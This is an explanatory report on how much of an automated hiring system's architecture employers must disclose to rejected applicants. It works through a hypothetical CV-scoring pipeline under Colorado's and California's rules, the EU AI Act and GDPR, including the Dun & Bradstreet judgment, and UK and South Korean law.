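These inventories usually go to customers' security and purchasing staff, and sometimes to regulators. Suppliers rarely write them for the public, and a job applicant would have little use for a machine-readable file with hundreds of entries. But an employer could take three or four names from the file and put them in a notice that the applicant could read.

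A bare inventory also leaves out how the components work together. The employer would learn that its product contains a parser and a scoring model, but not that one feeds the other, what prompt connects them, or that a rule rejects everyone who scores below 70. The list might not show that people do some of the work by hand, and the employer would have to rely on the honesty of the company that compiled it.

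### Components that go unnamed or change

In March 2026 Cursor, which sells an AI tool for programmers, launched a model called Composer 2 under its own name. The announcement did not mention that Cursor had built Composer 2 on Kimi K2.5, a model whose weights the Chinese company Moonshot AI had released publicly. A user noticed the Kimi name in a technical identifier, and Cursor then confirmed the origin and conceded that it should have mentioned Kimi at the start. Moonshot said Cursor was using the model under an authorised commercial arrangement, so the complaint was about disclosure rather than theft.

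Cursor had trained the model further and could reasonably call the result its own. But a deployer may still need to know which model it started from, because a weakness in the original can survive further training, and some organisations restrict which countries' models they use. If the vendor in the hiring example had done what Cursor did, the employer could have told applicants in good faith that the vendor's own model summarised their CVs, with no way of knowing that this was misleading.

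A component can also change after the deployer has described it correctly. In September 2025, some ChatGPT users found that OpenAI was answering part of their conversations with a different model from the one they had selected. OpenAI had announced early that month that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which works through a problem before answering, but many people learned of the change only when the replies began to sound different. After complaints, OpenAI explained that the switch happened message by message and that users could ask ChatGPT which model was active.

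Anthropic was more open about a similar arrangement in June 2026. When it launched Claude Fable 5, it explained in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that another model, Claude Opus 4.8, would answer queries on some topics. It said this would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, and that the safeguards that trigger the switch would sometimes catch harmless requests. If a hiring product had the same fallback, a microbiologist's CV might go to one model and an accountant's to another, even if both had applied for the same management job. An employer that named only Fable 5 in its notice would be wrong about a few applicants, and it could identify them only if the vendor recorded which model handled each application.

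The documents also change. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 is dated June 9, and its changelog for June 11 lists corrections, including to figures that used the name Mythos instead of Fable. Anthropic also revised its description of one safeguard, which now causes a fallback to an Opus model. Publishing such a list is good practice, but a vendor that had saved the card on the first day would have passed on an outdated account of the safeguards.

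A deployer may not be able to tell when a supplier changes a model without telling anyone. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) compared several ways for a customer to detect when a provider advertises one model but secretly serves a cheaper one, such as a compressed version of the original. These included statistical tests on the output text and scores on standard benchmarks. Methods that rely on text alone had trouble detecting subtle substitutions and swaps that affected only some requests. A better method examines the probabilities that a model assigns to each possible next word, but many providers don't reveal them.

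Cai and colleagues studied whether customers could detect model substitution, so their results are not evidence that many providers do it. The results suggest that an employer should not expect to identify a model from its summaries. A simpler check would be to run the same 100 test CVs through the system every month. A jump in the scores would show that something had changed, and the employer could then ask the vendor what it was.

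### Colorado's rule for companies in the middle

Colorado has proposed requiring documentation to be passed along with the components of an AI system. Its new law on automated decision-making technology (ADMT), which applies from January 1, 2027, requires developers to give deployers documentation, but it does not specify what happens when one developer's product contains another's. In August 2026, the state's attorney general published draft rules to address this. The Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* would create a new category, the "midstream developer". Byte Back (2026), a law firm's blog, points out that this category does not appear in the statute. The attorney general scheduled a public hearing on the draft for October 26.

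A midstream developer is a company that builds someone else's covered ADMT into its own covered product and supplies that product to a deployer or another developer. "Covered" means the technology materially influences an important decision, such as one about a job or a loan. The company would have to "reasonably obtain" the documentation for each covered component and make it available to those further down the chain. The draft's example is a company that builds an application on other firms' language models and sells it to customers, who add their own data.

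The vendor in the hiring example seems to fit this description. It would have to ask the parser's developer and the AI laboratory for their documentation and make it available to the employer. Under the draft, a developer's documentation must give deployers a meaningful understanding of known limitations and risks. So if the parser's developer knew about the trouble with two-column CVs, the employer should hear about it. The draft also calls for developers to include, where appropriate, instructions for working out the main factors behind a particular output. The employer would need these instructions to explain a score of 61.

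Some information may still not reach the deployer. The duty covers only components that are covered ADMT, and a parser's developer might argue that its software merely copies text. That argument looks weak when two missing years decided the outcome, but a regulator or a court might have to settle it. As drafted, the duty applies when the product goes to a developer or deployer that "further configures" it. The employer did so when it chose 70 as the cut-off, but an employer that accepted the vendor's default settings might not count.

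Developers may withhold trade secrets, but they would have to name the legal authority for doing so and still provide enough information in some other form to meet the law's requirements. This should discourage blanket refusals. Byte Back also reports that the attorney general asked for comments on how to divide responsibility when a vendor operates the technology on the deployer's behalf. Many hiring products probably work that way, since the employer only logs in to a website.

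The August draft also appears to cite the wrong section. It requires midstream developers to collect the documentation that developers create under section 6-1-1704 of the state's statutes. Elsewhere, the draft treats that section as covering what deployers tell consumers after an adverse decision, and section 6-1-1702 as covering developers' documentation. Read literally, the rule would require midstream developers to collect documents that their suppliers have no duty to write.

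Even with the right section number, the employer would receive documents about components under the rule. Neither the duty to pass them on nor the list of what they must contain requires anyone to state the order of the steps, so the employer would still have to work that out with the vendor. The applicant depends on what the employer learns, because the Colorado Department of Law's draft requires a deployer to tell her the system's developer and version only to the extent that the deployer has received the necessary information.

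## What European law requires

The European Union regulates hiring systems like the one in the example mainly through two laws. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, gives developers and deployers duties that depend on how risky a system is. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people rights over the use of their personal data. Neither law requires an employer to send applicants a full account of its system's architecture. That account goes to regulators under the AI Act, but the rejected applicant can demand a short, intelligible part of it under the GDPR, as the EU's highest court interpreted that law in 2025.

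### Who receives what under the AI Act

Annex III of the AI Act lists high-risk uses, including recruitment, credit scoring and access to public benefits. Angene (2026), in *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI*, explains that the draft treats tools that materially influence employment decisions as high-risk, even if a person makes the final decision.

The developer of a high-risk system must write one set of documents for the authorities and another for deployers. Article 11 requires technical documentation for the authorities, which under Annex IV must describe how the software components feed into one another, how the developer used other companies' pre-trained models or tools, and what human oversight the system needs. An official with this file could learn nearly everything an architecture disclosure would contain, but the applicant has no right to see the file. Smaller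 developers may use a simplified form. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, a 2026 amendment extended this option to companies with fewer than 750 employees and an annual turnover of up to €150 million, which probably includes many vendors of hiring software.

Article 13 of the AI Act requires the vendor to give the deployer instructions for use. They cover the system's purpose, accuracy, known risks, input data and human oversight. A warning about two-column CVs would belong in them. But the vendor could write complete instructions without naming the language model or giving the order of the system's steps.

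Under Article 25, anyone who supplies a component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with the system's developer on the information they will provide, with an exception for some open-source software. Unlike the duty in Colorado's draft rules, this one applies whether or not the component is itself covered technology, so it would clearly reach the parser's developer. The 2026 amendment also made breaches of this duty subject to fines.

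The people affected receive much less information. *Article 26*, in the European Commission's online edition, requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to the use of a high-risk system. The duty extends to systems that only assist with decisions, so it covers all 1,000 applicants. A deployer could meet it with a single sentence. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using such a system in the workplace, but that does not help outside applicants.

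Article 50 concerns people who deal with an AI system directly. According to the University of Greifswald's *EU Commission Opens Consultation on Draft Guidelines for AI Transparency Obligations*, developers must ensure that people know when they are interacting with AI, while deployers must disclose things such as deepfakes and emotion recognition. If a chatbot interviewed the applicant, its developer would have to ensure she knew it was AI. A parser that reads her file in the background probably falls outside the rule, because she never interacts with it.

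*Article 86* of the AI Act, in the European Commission's edition, comes closest to giving a rejected job applicant an account of the system. It applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system and the decision significantly affects someone in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer to explain clearly what part the system played in the decision and what the main elements of the decision were. To answer honestly, the deployer would have to reveal that the system rejected her without a recruiter's involvement, but would not have to name the system's component models.

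| Duty in the AI Act | Who receives the information | Order of steps | Component models | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11) | Authorities | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Instructions for use (Article 13) | Deployer | Not required | Not required | Yes, as oversight measures |
| Notice of a high-risk system (Article 26) | Affected person | No | No | No |
| Notice of interaction (Article 50) | Person dealing with the AI | No | No | No |
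| Explanation (Article 86) | Affected person, on request | Only the AI system's role | No | Probably, as part of that role |

### When the duties begin

The EU postponed many of these duties in July 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), by the European Parliament and Council, moved the start date for Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III. The legislators' main reason was that technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Articles 11, 13, 25 and 26 are in those sections, so the employer does not yet have to give the notice required by Article 26. Article 50 was not postponed, apart from a few months' grace for marking the output of some existing generative systems. The Commission confirms in its *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) that the article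 has applied since 2 August 2026.

The status of Article 86 is less clear. It is in Chapter IX, which the amendment did not postpone. The law firm White & Case notes in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the delay is limited to Chapter III. The right to an explanation therefore appears to have existed since August 2026.

But two other provisions, read literally, prevent applicants from using Article 86 yet, even though it is in force. Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, does not apply to Annex III uses until December 2027. The amended Article 111 is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system was on the market before that date, the Act, apart from its list of banned practices, applies to the system's operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date. Every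 hiring system in use today was on the market before then. A court could interpret these provisions more generously, but it would be unwise to rely on that.

The exemption for existing systems could last for many years. The European Parliament and Council explain in the amendment's preamble that the exemption depends on when the first unit of a given type and model went on the market. If the vendor sold its first copy in November 2027, it could sell the same design to a new employer in 2029. That employer would apparently not have to give its applicants the notice or the Article 86 explanation.

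Soares (2026), in *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*, reported criticism of this provision while the amendment was still being negotiated. Laura Caroli, who helped negotiate the original Act, said products such as hiring systems could stay outside it indefinitely. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the European Parliament, called the provision a loophole and warned that it rewards companies for getting their riskiest systems onto the market early.

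Updates may end the exemption for many products. If the vendor replaces the language model, that might count as a significant change in design, but it probably wouldn't if the employer only lowers the cut-off from 70 to 65. Developers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if nothing changes, but private employers have no such deadline.

### What the GDPR already provides

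The GDPR already applies to the hiring system, regardless of the system's age. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. Recital 71, part of the law's preamble, gives online recruiting without human intervention as an example.

A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract, if the law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. In 2018 guidelines, European data protection authorities accepted that an employer with tens of thousands of applications might need to sift them automatically. That case is harder to make for 1,000 applications, which one recruiter could read in 50 hours at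 three minutes each.

Articles 13 to 15 entitle people to information about such decisions. Article 13 applies when a company collects data from the person herself, and Article 14 when it gets the data elsewhere. Both require the company to inform her without being asked. Article 15 lets her request the information. Under all three, the company must tell her that it makes automated decisions, provide "meaningful information about the logic involved", and explain what the processing could mean for her.

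The word "solely" limits these rights considerably. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) gives the example of a bank employee who refuses a loan on an AI system's recommendation. If she does more than rubber-stamp the recommendation, Article 22 does not apply. It also does not apply to the applicants whose CVs the recruiter really considered.

For years scholars also disagreed about whether the GDPR gives people a right to have an individual decision explained. Recital 71 mentions such a right, but a recital does not create a right by itself, and none of the articles uses the word "explanation" in this context. The Court of Justice resolved much of the dispute in February 2025.

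### The Dun & Bradstreet case

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, concerned a woman known as CK. A mobile phone operator refused her a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which sells credit assessments, had calculated automatically that she was not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind its assessment.

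The company went to court, arguing that because of a trade secret it did not have to tell CK more than it already had. It had told her, among other things, that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". An Austrian federal court ruled against the company in October 2019. But the City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the company had done enough, even though it had told CK nothing more, so she went to court again.

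The Vienna Administrative Court appointed an expert, who listed what CK would need:

- the personal data that the company had used
- the mathematical formula behind the score
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data received the same value

The expert also wanted the company to let CK check this information by listing the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. The Vienna court had good reason to want a check, because the information CK had received, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good, yet the operator had refused her for poor creditworthiness.

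The Vienna court asked the Court of Justice how much the GDPR required. The judges answered that CK could demand an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her personal data to reach the result. They chose those words partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. Where the English text has "logic", the Czech uses a word for procedure and the Polish a word for principles. Their more important argument, based on the purpose of the explanation, was that people need to understand the reasons for an automated decision before they can contest it, so a right to contest without an explanation would not fully protect them.

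The Court of Justice also held that a company cannot comply by simply handing over a complex formula, such as an algorithm, or a detailed description of every step in the process, because neither is concise and intelligible. An employer that sent an applicant a 40-page process manual would therefore not comply, even if every page were accurate. The explanation has to let her understand which of her personal data the employer used, and the employer has to give one even if the system is complex.

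The judges thought that, for a credit score, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation that Wachter and colleagues proposed. The judges also held that the company must explain any difference between the result it reported to her and the one it used to assess her.

The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They treated the accuracy of CK's data as a matter for her ordinary right of access, which lets her obtain and check her personal data, including data the company generated, such as her credit profile. She has no automatic right to the formula or to other people's scores.

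### What happens when a company claims a trade secret

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data if it would reveal a business secret of the company or a third party. The Court of Justice held that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies when an explanation would reveal other people's personal data, as the expert's list of scores might have done.

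Under this procedure an independent official can examine a formula that CK may never see, so the company no longer decides alone what stays secret. But the process can take longer than most people would persist over a phone contract or a single job application. More than five years passed between the Austrian ruling in CK's favour and the judgment of the Court of Justice, and the Vienna court still had to apply that judgment.

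### What the rejected applicant could obtain

The employer's rule rejected the applicant before any recruiter saw her CV, so hers looks like a solely automated decision. If she makes a request under Article 15, a good reply might read:

> Software extracted your work history from your CV. A model compared a summary of it with the job description and gave you 61 out of 100. We automatically reject applications that score below 70. We recorded three years of relevant experience. If we had recorded five, you would have scored 74.

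She could spot the mistake in a minute. The reply briefly discloses the architecture and explains the decision. The judgment appears to require both, because the judges wrote of a right to an explanation of the mechanism and of its result. The employer would not have to name the language model or the parser's supplier. But it could not answer "A human reviews applications", because no human reviewed hers and the employer must describe the procedure it actually applied.

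She could also ask for her extracted data and compare them with her CV. If the vendor said its scoring method was secret, the employer could not refuse to explain the method to her on that basis alone. It would have to submit the method to the authority or a court. The employer may never have received the method, but the GDPR lets an authority demand information directly from a company that processes data on another's behalf, as many vendors probably do.

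All of this depends on her asking, and she may see no reason to. Articles 13 and 14 may help. They contain the same phrase about "the logic involved" as Article 15, and the Court of Justice treats the three articles as a whole. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes Articles 13 and 14 as concerning a system's general logic. An employer that knows its rule will reject people automatically should therefore describe that logic to all 1,000 applicants when it collects their data.

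Such a notice could not include anyone's score, so the employer would have to explain that software extracts the data, a model scores them, and nobody reads applications below 70. This is the closest European law comes to a general duty to disclose architecture. How much detail the notice must give is uncertain, because CK's case concerned a request made after the decision. In practice, employers may describe far less of the procedure, as those in the ICO's study often did under similar British rules.

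The 150 applicants whom a recruiter considered cannot rely on the Dun & Bradstreet judgment in the same way. Article 86 of the AI Act could eventually help them, because it does not require a decision to be fully automated. It applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right, so it mainly fills the gap that the GDPR leaves when people take part in a decision. An opinion piece from the research programme AlgoSoc questions how much Article 86 adds if the GDPR already contains a right to explanation, but concludes that it can still be useful. The consumer federation BEUC, in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That would extend the purpose behind the judgment to decisions in which a person was involved.

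### Proposed changes to Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 of the GDPR as part of its Digital Omnibus package. The change would have let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it instead. The employer with 1,000 applications could have claimed this necessity even though a person could read them all in 50 hours.

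The Council, which represents the member states' governments, seems to have had little interest in changing Article 22. The digital rights network EDRi, in *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), found that the Council's first compromise text had dropped the changes to that article. The wider package then stalled. Il Sole 24 Ore, an Italian newspaper, reported that the Council presidency had failed to get its text approved and that the task had passed to the Irish presidency, which began in July 2026. In August, White & Case described the GDPR amendments as still under negotiation. The existing Article 22 applies until the Parliament and the Council agree on a text.

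### The United Kingdom and South Korea

The UK kept its own version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, then relaxed the rule on automated decisions in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Since February 2026, companies there have generally been free to make significant decisions without human involvement, although stricter limits apply if they use sensitive data, such as information about health. They must still give the person information about the decision and let her respond, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British employer would therefore not have to show that automatic rejection was necessary for a contract, but it would have to give the rejected applicant much the same safeguards afterwards as an employer in the EU. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment does not bind British courts, but they may take it into account.

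South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, includes hiring and loan assessment among the areas where AI may count as "high-impact". Companies that offer products or services based on such AI must tell users so in advance. They must also plan how to explain the results and the main criteria, and how to give an overview of the training data, as far as this is technically feasible.

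The Korean law distinguishes users from the people affected. In the hiring example, the user would probably be the employer, so the vendor could notify the employer and the applicant might never hear of it. Under the Act's general principles, affected people should receive a clear explanation of the main criteria and principles behind a result, within technical and reasonable limits, but the Act sets out no procedure for demanding one. The rejected applicant would probably do better under Korea's Personal Information Protection Act, which since March 2024 has let people request an explanation of a fully automated decision.

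## What Colorado and California require from January 2027

Under European law, rejected applicants mostly have to ask how an employer decided. From January 1, 2027, Colorado and California will require employers to disclose part of this without being asked. In Colorado, employers must write to people they have rejected with the help of automated decision-making technology (ADMT) and describe what it did. In California, some employers must describe the process before it starts. Neither state requires a full account of the architecture, but both require much more than older American law, which required only reasons.

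### Credit notices, the older American model

Since the 1970s, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has required American lenders that turn down an application to state their principal reasons or tell the applicant that she can ask for them. Regulation B, which implements the act, rules out empty reasons such as "our internal standards" or "you did not reach the qualifying score". A typical notice gives a reason such as the applicant's income or length of employment.

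The Fair Credit Reporting Act covers decisions that rely on a report from a credit bureau or a background-check company. The lender, landlord or employer must name the company that supplied the report and tell the person that she can get a free copy and dispute mistakes in it. If a credit score contributed to the refusal, they must also give her the score and the main factors that affected it. An employer must give a candidate a copy of the report before rejecting her because of it.

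These notices help people find errors in their data but contain almost nothing about architecture. A bank could replace its loan officers with a chain of five models without changing the notice it sends.

### Which decisions Colorado's act covers

Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024 and replaced it before it took effect. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), the bill's official page, shows that the replacement was introduced on May 1, passed its final Senate vote 34 to 1 on May 12, and was signed by the governor on May 14. The new act drops the earlier law's compulsory risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care, as Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act* explains, and much of what remains concerns disclosure.

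The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* applies to decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care, and essential government services and benefits. It covers ADMT that "materially influences" such a decision, meaning its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome. The hypothetical hiring system easily meets this test for the 850 people below the cut-off, because the score alone decided their applications.

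The 150 people whom a recruiter considered are a harder case. The attorney general asked the public to choose between two definitions of a trivial factor. Under the first, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips' *Colorado releases proposed rulebook for AI assisted hiring and employment decisions*, the law would probably cover a decision that an output merely nudged. Under the second, the output would not count if independent factors played a significantly larger role. The attorney general has since chosen the second, according to Crenshaw's *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (2026), written for the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation. A candidate whom the recruiter rejected after reading her CV closely might therefore receive no disclosure.

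Crenshaw also reports that a deployer can cite a consistently applied "hard cut-off" as evidence that its ADMT did not materially influence a decision. The employer might make this argument about its cut-off of 70. The argument looks weak, because the cut-off applies to a score that a model produced, and the legislature listed scoring among the ways an output can affect a decision.

The act also excludes tools used solely to summarise or organise information for human review. Suppose another employer has a language model summarise every CV, and a recruiter reads only the summaries. If the model leaves out two years of a candidate's career, she may be rejected without any right to a disclosure, because the system never scored or ranked her. The employer in the main example would find it harder to rely on this exclusion, since its summaries go to a scoring model rather than to a person.

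### What the act requires at each stage

The first disclosure comes before the deployer uses the system. It must give clear notice that it used or will use covered ADMT in a decision affecting the person, and explain how she can find out more. A prominent public notice close to where she deals with the organisation is enough. The employer could put this beside the button for submitting an application:

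> We use automated decision-making technology to help decide whom to interview. Follow this link for more information.

This is a notice of AI use, and it would tell all 1,000 applicants very little.

The second disclosure follows an adverse outcome, such as a refusal or materially worse terms. Within 30 days of the decision, the deployer must provide a plain-language description of what it decided and what role the ADMT played. It must also explain how the person can request details, correct her data and ask for human review. The 850 rejected applicants would receive this disclosure without having to suspect anything or write to anyone.

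On request, the employer must provide the name of the covered ADMT, its version number if it has one, the developer's name, and the types, categories and sources of personal data the ADMT used. The employer owes the version number, developer's name and data details only to the extent that the developer has given it the necessary information.

Naming a system can leave out much of its architecture. If the vendor sells the whole chain as a single product, the employer can probably answer with the names of the product and the vendor, without mentioning the parser's developer or the AI laboratory. The list of details refers to one ADMT and one developer, although someone could argue that every component is a covered ADMT of its own, because the act also treats a company that designs a component for such a system as a developer.

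The version number can help an applicant challenge a decision. If a researcher later finds that version 4 of the product loses dates from two-column CVs, an applicant who knows that version 4 assessed her has a specific reason to complain. Developers must notify deployers of material updates, and both must keep, for at least three years, enough records to show compliance.

A deployer may withhold trade secrets, but it has to tell the person that it has withheld something.

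### Where the rules and the lawsuit stand

The legislature left the attorney general to decide much of what these disclosures must contain, and he must adopt rules by January 1, 2027. His department filed a draft on August 11, 2026, issued a revised "interim" draft on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. On October 28, EPIC, a US privacy organisation, still described the rules as proposed, and no final version seems to have appeared by early December.

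The two drafts number their rules differently. The duty to name data sources, for example, is in Rule 6.6 of the August draft and Rule 7.6 of the October draft. According to Crenshaw, the October draft also adds a presumption that the deployer knows where its vendor's data came from. The other requirements below come from the August draft unless attributed to the October one, and the final rules may change them.

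Employers have little time to prepare. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups pressed for changes at the October hearing, partly because of the short deadline. The attorney general's department has replied that it will focus at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Davis Polk reads the act's start date as conditional on the rules being ready, but the Colorado Attorney General's page, *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, gives January 1 without that condition.

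The AI company xAI sued in April 2026 over Colorado's 2024 law. Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, reported on October 8 that the litigation was continuing and that enforcement was suspended. The legislature has repealed the provisions that xAI originally challenged, so it is unclear how far the suspension protects anyone who breaks the new act after January 1.

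### What the draft rules add

The act requires a description of the ADMT's role. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft would require a much fuller account, in which the deployer also describes the role of any human reviewers and of any other ADMT "or similar systems". In one of the draft's examples, an employer discloses a useful piece of the architecture by telling a candidate that it gave an automated score the same weight as the scores from the employees who interviewed her.

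The deployer must also give the principal reasons for the outcome. Under the draft, as under Regulation B, it is not enough to cite internal standards or policies. If a score was one of the reasons, the deployer must disclose the person's score and identify the personal data behind it. If a fact about the person triggered an automatic refusal, the deployer must tell her so.

The draft treats inferences similarly. If a system guesses an applicant's socioeconomic status from where she has lived and worked, and the employer rejects her partly because of that guess, the employer would have to disclose the inference and the data it was based on. A list of data categories would show only that the system had her address, which most applicants would expect.

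On request, the deployer would have to name each source of personal data. The draft requires both the original source and any intermediary, so a deployer that got court records through a data broker would have to name the court and the broker, not just "public records". A prospective tenant whose landlord has mistaken her for someone with the same name and an eviction record needs this information to know whom to contact. It matters less to an applicant who supplied her own CV. Business groups would rather disclose categories of sources than names.

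The strictest provision concerns deployers that do not understand their own systems. A deployer would fail to comply if it could not explain how the ADMT influenced the decision, explain how it used the person's data, or accurately give the principal reasons. The act excuses a deployer from giving some of the details a person can request if the developer never supplied them, but it has no such exception for the description of the ADMT's role. If a vendor refuses to explain an applicant's score of 61, the employer would have to get an explanation, find another vendor or stop using the score.

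This gives employers a strong reason to ask questions before they buy, and the draft rule for midstream developers should help them get answers about components. But an employer could satisfy the provision without knowing its whole chain. The vendor might accurately tell it that the scoring model relied mainly on length of experience, and nobody would have to discover that the parser had got that length wrong.

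An exception in the August draft could also remove much of this information. A deployer that must send a notice under either of the federal credit laws can use that notice instead, if it adds the instructions for requesting details and the explanation of the person's rights. In the draft's example, an employer uses ADMT that draws on a background report to choose 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The employer may send the other 77 the federal notice with those additions. The federal notice for job candidates concerns the report and the company that supplied it, so the 77 might never learn what the ADMT did, whether a person was involved, or why they were rejected.

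That result is hard to reconcile with the act, whose similar provision for creditors accepts a federal notice only if it also meets the state's disclosure requirements. If the exception remains in the final rules, an employer that buys a background report could have to disclose less about its AI.

### The notice the applicant would receive

The employer in the main example used only the applicant's CV, so the federal credit laws do not apply. Under the August draft, it could send her this:

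> We have not selected you for an interview. An automated system was the sole basis for this decision, and no employee reviewed your application. Software extracted information from your CV, a language model summarised it, and another model compared the summary with the job description. You scored 61 out of 100, which led to automatic rejection. The principal reason for your score was the length of your relevant experience, which the system assessed from the employment history in your CV. This link gives the system's name, version and developer, and the types, categories and sources of personal data it used. You can use this second link to request your personal data and correct anything inaccurate. You can also use it to ask for a person to review and reconsider the decision, to the extent commercially reasonable.

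This is much better than "other candidates were a closer match". She learns that nobody read her application and that the problem was her experience. She has the five years of experience the job asked for, so she has some reason to be suspicious.

The second sentence of the second paragraph, about the parser and the language model, is the easiest for an employer to leave out. The draft requires the employer to describe the role of "other ADMT or similar systems" where applicable, but an employer that had bought the chain as one product might say there were no others. The applicant would then learn about only two steps, a score and a rejection.

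Even the fuller version leaves out several things:

- the three years of experience that the system recorded
- the cut-off of 70
- the names of the parser and the language model, even if she follows the link
- the parser's trouble with two-column CVs
- how her score compared with those of other applicants

The missing three years matter most, but the employer does not seem to have to state the length of employment it used. Under the draft, it is specific enough to tell someone that an outcome was based on her "credit score and length of employment". Contestability's *Making review rights usable* presents an objection to this that Kerry Thornhill, a graduate student, filed with the department in October. Thornhill argues that an applicant who is told that the employer considered her "employment information" doesn't know what to investigate, but if she is told that it recorded four months of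 relevant experience and required twelve, she can question the record, the requirement or the way the employer applied it. Stating the length of employment used would help the woman with the missing years in the same way.

The draft is less clear about the cut-off. In one of its examples of an adequate disclosure, an applicant learns that her credit score of 580 was an automatic denial factor, but not what score she needed. In another, an applicant for a housing grant learns that her income exceeded the programme's limit of $75,000. An employer could reasonably follow either example and would probably prefer the first.

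The act requires developers to tell deployers about known limitations, but deployers don't have to tell the people affected, so the employer would not have to tell her about the parser's weakness. The draft allows, but does not require, employers to include comparisons with other applicants, such as the five most common results and how many people received each.

Another rule in the draft, which fits her situation almost exactly, requires the deployer to disclose when an adverse outcome resulted from incomplete information and to specify what was missing. But the parser did not flag the missing years, so the employer has no reason to apply the rule.

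### How she could get from the notice to the mistake

She can find the missing years by requesting her personal data. According to Crenshaw, the October draft counts a system's final score, rank or recommendation, and any other inferences about her, as personal data that a deployer must hand over. Her data should also include the work history that the parser extracted. If a vendor or another company holds her data, the employer must send her a list of every such company within 15 days, with the categories of data each holds and instructions for exercising her rights. She might learn who supplied the parser from that list, even though the notice didn't name the supplier.

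The employer has 30 days to send the notice, and Colorado's privacy law normally allows 45 days to answer a request for data. If the employer takes the full time for both, she would get the extracted fields about two and a half months after it rejected her, and it may have filled the job by then.

Once she has the fields, she can have the three years corrected to five. She can't demand a correction of the score, because the act exempts scores, predictions and opinions. The act also doesn't expressly require the employer to rerun the system on the corrected data, so she would need the human review too. The reviewer must look at the relevant primary evidence, which in her case surely includes the CV, and must not simply accept the system's output. A reviewer who compared the CV with the extracted fields would see the error.

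The employer owes her this review only "to the extent commercially reasonable". It could claim that it cannot review all 850 applications again, but it would have to review only those of people who asked. If 85 asked and each review took ten minutes, a recruiter would need about 14 hours.

If the employer sends a vague notice or none at all, the applicant can't sue it under the act, because only the attorney general can enforce the disclosure duties. Until 2030, he must first give the employer 60 days to fix the violation if he thinks it can be fixed. This may eventually get her a proper notice, but it won't get her the interview. She could still sue under existing discrimination law if she had grounds.

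### What California requires

California's regulations come under the California Consumer Privacy Act. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's act. California's regulations apply to fewer systems than Colorado's act, because a system counts as ADMT only if it substantially replaces human decision-making. They do not apply if a person who understands the output analyses it together with other relevant information and has the authority to change the decision. The automatic rejection of 850 people involves no such review, so the regulations would cover the employer if it is large enough.

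California requires more than Colorado does at the start. At or before the point when the business collects the data it will process, it must give a prominent notice that explains how the ADMT works. The business must list the kinds of personal data that influence the result, and explain what sort of result the system produces and what happens to it next. The business also has to disclose whether the output is the only factor, what a human does, and what alternative process is available to people who opt out. The central part of the employer's notice might read:

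> We use automated decision-making technology to choose whom to interview. It scores your application from 0 to 100 based on your employment history, education and skills. We automatically reject low-scoring applications based on the score alone. A recruiter considers the rest.

All 1,000 applicants would see this before submitting a CV. It shows where humans are involved and how the score is used, so it would be very hard to publish alongside "A human reviews applications". It also describes the process more fully than anything Colorado requires before a decision. But it presents the whole chain as one "technology", so an applicant would not learn that a parser and a language model come before the score, or who supplied them.

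After the decision, she has a right of access, but she has to make a request. The business must then tell her the system's purpose, how the system processed her information to produce the output, what the output was, and how the business used it. Zweifel-Keegan adds that the answer covers the parameters behind the output and any use of it in future decisions. The answer should tell her that she scored 61 and give her a fair idea why. If the parameters include the recorded three years, she will learn what Colorado's notice left out.

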